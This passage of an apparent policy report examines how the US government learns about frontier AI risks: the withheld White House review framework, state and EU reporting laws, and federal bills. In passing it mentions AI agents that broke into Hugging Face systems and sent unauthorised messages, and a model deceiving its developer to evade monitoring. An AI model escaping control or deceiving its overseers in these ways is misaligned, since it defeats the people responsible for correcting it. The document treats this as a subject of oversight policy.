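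Critics who otherwise disagree on most things have objected to the secrecy of the White House framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, which wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objected to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

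**The records lawsuit.** Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, terms of participation and legal basis, and the names of the companies involved. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. It argued that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for failures like the Hugging Face break-in.

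*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the White House science office soon released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In mid-September the nonprofit narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the office's list.

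| Records withheld | Pages | The government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security (Exemption 1); the 2015 cyber information-sharing law (Exemption 3); privileged internal or presidential communications (Exemption 5) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications (Exemption 5) |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information (Exemption 4) |

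The government has a reasonable case for withholding the messages. It argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists given to the cyber office for national security purposes, and Exemption 4 exists to protect that kind of information. A public list would also show spies which organisations had early access to powerful models.

The office's case for withholding the framework looks weaker. The office wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and in August a White House official seemed to treat the framework as unclassified, telling reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but the 2009 order on classification requires a senior official to direct this. Exemption 5 normally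 covers advice given before a decision, but the White House had already finished the framework and presented it to companies. The 2015 law protects threat information that companies share, and it isn't obvious why that would include rules the government wrote.

A judge might still accept that some passages are sensitive, such as any that describe how agencies secure the models. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from protected material, so the government also has to defend its position that it can't release any paragraph of the seven pages. Courts read the exemptions narrowly and make the agency justify its refusal, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

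The government identified the draft order as the record covering the framework's legal authority, so outsiders still don't know which statute, if any, the framework relies on.

Even a successful records request can take too long to be useful. The backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Several new frontier models can go through review in that time.

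### Three versions of a report

Officials could prepare three versions of a report, though much of the argument over secrecy assumes they must either publish it or keep it secret. The table uses Heron 3, the invented model that broke into 22 of 40 practice networks in May, up from 13 in March.

| Version | Readers | What it would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidential report | CAISSI, the NSA, and specialists at other agencies for their own subjects | All test results and conditions, bypass techniques, internal use, plans | Details of unrepaired flaws, which go only to the clearinghouse and software makers |
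| Version for Congress | Committees that oversee AI, intelligence and commerce | The rise from 13 to 22, the threshold crossed, the government's own results, any disagreement with the company, what agencies did | Bypass techniques, customer lists |
| Public summary | Anyone | The main finding, who checked it and for how long, whether they got similar results | Attack methods, classified thresholds, training plans |

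Congress needs its own version of the report because its members must judge the agencies as well as the model. Members who see only the company's results can't tell whether officials ignored a warning. FOIA's exemptions don't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, although presidents have often resisted its requests on other grounds. Committee staff with the right clearances should also be able to read the full report. Otherwise, they would have to trust the agencies to summarize their own conduct.

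A public summary would give attackers little new information, because system cards often include similar scores. Whoever writes the summary could state whether anything they removed would change the conclusion, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for embedded assessors.

Publishing summaries is more difficult for unreleased models. Publishing one immediately might reveal a company's plans to its rivals, but if officials waited for release, they would never publish summaries for some models. CAISI could publish combined results for unnamed models every six months. With only a few leading companies, rivals might sometimes guess which model was which, so the figures would have to be fairly rough.

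Some companies may report less if they expect the public to see any of what they report. Officials can reduce this risk by marking each field of the reporting template "confidential", "for Congress" or "public" before a company fills it in, and by changing the marking later only if the company agrees.

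## Whether reporting should become a legal duty

Marking fields as confidential helps only if a company sends a report. California and the European Union already require developers of the most powerful models to report some of what they find, and New York will from January 2027. Members of Congress have proposed several versions of a federal duty to report, but none had become law by December 2026.

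### What California, New York and Europe require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act in early 2026 to follow California's law more closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
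|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU; the strictest duties usually start at 10²⁵ operations |
| What | Public safety policy and release report; confidential summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | Public safety policy and release report; incidents; a registration statement | Confidential model report with test results; incidents |
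| When | At release; every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | At release; incidents within 72 hours | Before release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Form | Mostly the company's choice | Mostly the company's choice | Set headings, mostly free text |
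| To whom | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% penalty would be $150 million, while California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million.

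Europe also asks for the fullest report. Companies can choose to follow its code of practice to show that they meet the Act's binding rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a "model report" with its test results, its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable, and any reports by outside evaluators. The report also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which should help officials spot a test that was too easy or a grader that was too lenient. California requires only a summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, in as much detail as the company thinks fit.

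Apart from what companies publish, little of this information seems to reach federal agencies. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't require it to, and that permission doesn't cover the quarterly summaries. European officials have to keep model reports confidential, and the AI Act has no provision for sharing those reports with the US government. EU officials may therefore have read a fuller report on an American model than any US official has, unless the company also sent the US government a copy.

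It's too early to judge California's law, SB 53, by its results, because the quarterly summaries are confidential and the state's first public account of incidents isn't due until January 2027. But the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, shows a weakness in the law's wording. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody seems to have been hurt. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could probably have argued either that the company had to report the break-in or that it didn't. Europe's rules may not have applied, since the model hadn't been released.

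### Federal proposals

In December 2025, Trump ordered the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, one that would override conflicting state laws. A year later, no such standard is in force. The FCC would probably face a lawsuit if it adopted one, because Congress created it to regulate communications by wire and radio and has never clearly given it power over AI developers.

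In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

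| Proposal | Who reports, and to whom | What, and in what form | When | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones; to the Commerce Department | Machine-readable release report with results; summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | At or before release; every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
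| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Developers of the most powerful models; to the Energy Department | Participation in federal testing; materials on request | Before deployment | At least $1 million a day | In committee since September 2025 |
| Warner's July bill (S. 5061) | Providers of frontier models; to the NSA and NIST | Access to the model, including its weights; registration | 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | In committee since July 2026 |
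| Senate duty-of-care talks | AI companies; to the commerce secretary | Proof of reasonable precautions | When the secretary asks | Under negotiation | Stalled in September 2026 |
| Cantwell's principles | Frontier developers; to the public and government | Risks and precautions; incidents; continuous testing | No deadlines yet | Undecided, civil or criminal | Principles only, October 2026 |

Most of these proposals would give officials a model to test, or notify them that something went wrong, without clearly requiring the company's own results. The main exception is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require a developer to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model. The developer could redact trade secrets and sensitive details, but Commerce would get the full version. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary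 every three months of the risks from models they use internally. They would need Commerce's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas California lets companies set one themselves.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an assessor licensed by Commerce. The assessor would report at least every six months and send each report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for softer wording before officials saw it.

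The bill's definition of an incident is also wider than California's. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. The 72 hours start when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Under this bill, the unauthorised messages that an OpenAI team noticed in late May might have led to a report by early June, about seven weeks before the company's public announcement. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that a few agents misusing a server didn't qualify.

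A developer could file the release report on the day the model goes on sale, which would give officials no advance notice. The quarterly summaries would cover earlier internal use, but the bill doesn't require them to include test scores.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department could ask for code, training data and weights, so it could presumably ask for test results too. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were still pressing for a vote in September.

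Senator Warner has backed two bills. His July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the NSA access to a model 21 days before release. It would also create a board to recommend standard formats for model cards, but companies could ignore the recommendations. Incident reporting would stay voluntary. A company that failed to provide access would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was on sale without "voluntary security guidance" from the NSA, so the fine could depend partly on how quickly the NSA wrote that guidance.

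The second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

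Cruz was also negotiating a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is meeting a duty of care, meaning that it takes reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

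A duty of care would be a weak way to track AI progress. The secretary would have to know enough to ask, and a company could prove that it takes precautions without showing how capable its models are.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the negotiations over the Republican leadership's bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her alternative, in which NIST would set standards and both the government and outside groups would test models continuously. This could solve the problem of late results, but only if the law gave testers access to models before release. Her principles don't yet include legislative text.

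Congress has moved slowly even on less contentious measures. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

### What a duty would add

A legal duty would most obviously help with companies that don't want to report. Congressional Research Service analysts warned that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Alarming results would be more likely to go unreported than dull ones, because companies have more reason to withhold them.

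A duty to report would also make omissions easier to punish. As the *Safavian* case shows, prosecutors have trouble punishing someone for concealing a fact that the person had no legal duty to disclose. If a statute required companies to report all their main cyber and biology results, omitting a bad result would break the law. A company's lawyers would then have a reason to ask the testers whether the report was complete.

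In September, groups including Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued more broadly, in a letter to Senate leaders, that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The groups go too far in claiming that the public and lawmakers have no meaningful insight into frontier models, since system cards and outside tests reveal a fair amount. But they are right that companies control what they publish about models nobody else can use, which is the most important information.

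### The case for keeping reports voluntary

Voluntary arrangements can start as soon as both sides agree, whereas a legal duty can take years to define. CAISI was testing Mythos Preview by mid-April 2026, though no law required it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

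A legal duty to report need not take long to set up. Under Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department received its first survey responses within 11 months. Congress could also write the first deadlines into the statute, since an agency wouldn't need to define a quarterly date. But Biden's requirement was quick partly because it relied on an executive order, which is also why Trump could end it in a day. A new statute would probably take longer to set up and be harder to undo.

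Companies may tell officials more when they don't fear punishment. Aviation offers some support for this. Pilots and mechanics voluntarily report mistakes and near-misses to a NASA programme, which removes their names. The aviation regulator usually doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an honest mistake. Many would presumably say less if their reports went straight to an enforcement office.

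Aviation combines voluntary reporting with a legal duty on airlines and other aircraft operators to report serious accidents. AI companies could do the same, with a short required report on main results and incidents and a voluntary channel for rumours, half-understood results and minor near-misses.

The comparison with aviation is limited because a pilot who admits a mistake mostly risks a penalty, which the regulator can waive, while a company that reports a dangerous ability risks losing permission to sell the model. Officials shouldn't promise to ignore a real danger because the company was honest about it. Congress could still bar agencies from using a prompt, accurate report as grounds for a fine, while leaving them free to act on the danger. That would help with small failures, but it probably wouldn't reassure a company that expects a ban. Such a company might avoid running the test,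 as Kolt and colleagues feared. A duty to test would help, though a reluctant company could still test badly.

Legal rules can stay in force after the conditions they suited have changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, Commerce could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but couldn't lower it. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would have no duty to report it until Congress changed the law. Under a voluntary agreement, officials could ask for the results right away.

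Congress could avoid this by letting Commerce raise or lower the threshold, and by leaving the choice of tests to guidance that officials can revise every few months. That would raise a different objection, that flexible rules give officials more discretion. Khan notes that binding requirements normally have to go through public notice and comment, which slows changes but makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private.

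Few small companies would have to report under a high computing threshold. For example, if an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips are cheaper per operation, but a company that can afford such a training run could probably also cover the cost of writing a report a few pages long.

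Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that spends $50,000 adapting a large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer, because the original training counts toward the threshold along with later modifications. The startup would be exempt from the quarterly summaries, which apply only to large developers, but it might have to publish a release report. The sponsors could fix this by clearly exempting small modifications that don't add dangerous abilities. Khan also worries that audits and tests could burden startups when they first reach the frontier, though that is a better argument against compulsory audits than against a short report.

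House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that burdensome rules could smother American innovation, and Trump dismissed the urgency of regulation. Senator Mark Warner argued in an interview that the US can strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

Whether reporting should become a legal duty depends on what the duty involves. A 90-day wait before every release could matter a great deal in a close race, but a report that doesn't delay anything would mainly take staff time. If ten people worked on nothing else and each cost $500,000 a year, a company would spend $15 million over three years. That is 0.15% of the $10 billion in development spending that makes a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. China has its own reporting rules, which require companies to register many public chatbots with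 a regulator and assess their security before launch, though these rules are largely about political content.

A better reason to worry about China is that it might steal the reports. A legal duty would put details in government systems that some companies would otherwise have kept to themselves, which favours keeping the reports short.

**Political control** is the hardest objection to answer. An administration that receives every company's results could use them to punish a company it dislikes, or to demand changes that have nothing to do with safety. Politics already affects how the government buys AI. MeriTalk reported that the White House budget office told agencies to make sure their AI doesn't favour "ideological dogmas", which different administrations would define very differently.

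Voluntary reporting hasn't prevented political pressure. With no reporting law in place, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June using export controls and a private letter. A statute could at least impose a clearer procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A final order would have to include written reasons and the conditions for lifting it.

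The secretary could make this finding even if Commerce's own AI security official disagreed. The new procedure would also leave the old export-control powers in place unless Congress removed them. A company could give the government much more information while having little more protection than Anthropic had. Any reporting law should therefore limit what officials can do with the reports and require them to tell Congress when they use a report to restrict a model.

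The objections seem strong against a broad licensing system and fairly weak against a requirement to file short, regular reports. Most of the drawbacks come from delaying releases, storing too much sensitive detail or giving officials vague new powers, and Congress could require reports without doing any of these.

### Designs in between

OpenAI has proposed something close to a reporting duty. According to Khan, its June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI couldn't stop a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment.

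Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's plan is that it would work only as well as CAISI's staffing allows. This is a serious problem for government testing and a smaller one for company reports. If CAISI is too busy to test a model, the test never happens, but its staff can read a report a few days late, and the company has already committed itself to the numbers in it.

A duty to report within a few days of first internal use would have helped with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic would have had to tell officials about the model by early March. It would have helped less with Fable 5, because researchers at another company found the way around that model's safeguards. Although the duty itself would include no power to block a model, Commerce can still use export controls, so companies would still have some reason to make their reports sound reassuring.

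Another option is to fix the timetable and leave the format open. Every developer above the threshold would report on the same four dates each year, even if it had nothing new to report, but could reuse its system card or internal documents. Congress could start this quickly because nobody would have to agree on tests first.

The weakness is that officials might receive five reports they couldn't compare. Two companies with equally capable models could report 20% and 89% on the same test. Congress could fix this gradually by requiring, after the first year, one standard page with the same few test conditions for every company. The rest of the report would be free text. The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce set report formats but doesn't require it to.

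The government could also make reporting a condition of federal contracts, and agencies might be able to start doing so without a new law. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly made false claims to get paid under a contract could owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who exposed the fraud could receive part of the money. This gives staff a much stronger reason to speak up when a company leaves a biology test result out of its report than a voluntary scheme does.

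But either the company or the government can refuse a contract. In April 2026, CAISI was testing Mythos Preview while Trump's ban on federal use of Anthropic's products was in effect. A reporting duty that depended on contracts might have lapsed for the company whose model most needed attention. Agencies could also add political conditions to the same contracts. Contract terms look useful as a stopgap or as extra enforcement, but they would be a poor primary way to track the whole industry.

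Congress could instead require a company to send Commerce a copy of any safety report it gives to a state or foreign government. This would be less work than these federal proposals, none of which seems to include it. Commerce would immediately get the quarterly summaries that go to California and the model reports that go to European regulators, and companies would have almost nothing extra to write. Those reports would still have gaps, including Europe's weak coverage of models that companies never release. Companies might write more guardedly for European regulators if they knew that US officials would read the same document, but most of the facts would have to stay the same.

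### If federal law overrides state law

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state rules on the same subject, could increase or reduce what the government learns. A good federal law would send reports directly to agencies that can act on them, rather than to California's emergency services office. It could also cover companies that California's law misses and save developers from writing slightly different reports for several states. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards for this reason, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

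Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, there could be a period with neither. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days just to set up a way to receive reports. If a similar law ended California's requirements on the day it passed, each large developer could skip about two quarterly summaries. Across five companies, about ten reports would be missing, possibly from a period when several new models came out.

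A federal law with weaker duties could permanently reduce the information companies report. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a duty of care, companies might no longer have to send anyone a regular summary of the risks from using their models internally. The Commerce Department could ask for proof of precautions, but only for models it knew about. The public reports that accompany model releases, which federal officials can also read, might become optional too.

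The groups that wrote to Senate leaders want federal rules to be a minimum that states can add to. This would keep information available if the federal system is weak or a later administration stops enforcing it. But it would duplicate some reporting and perhaps create conflicting definitions of an incident. States could also demand sensitive details that they have little ability to protect, which is a good reason to give them copies of the federal report instead of letting them design their own.

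SB 53 already contains part of a compromise. California can let companies meet its incident-reporting rule by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Congress could do the same for every reporting duty, ending each state requirement only after Commerce has received the first full set of federal reports that replaces it.
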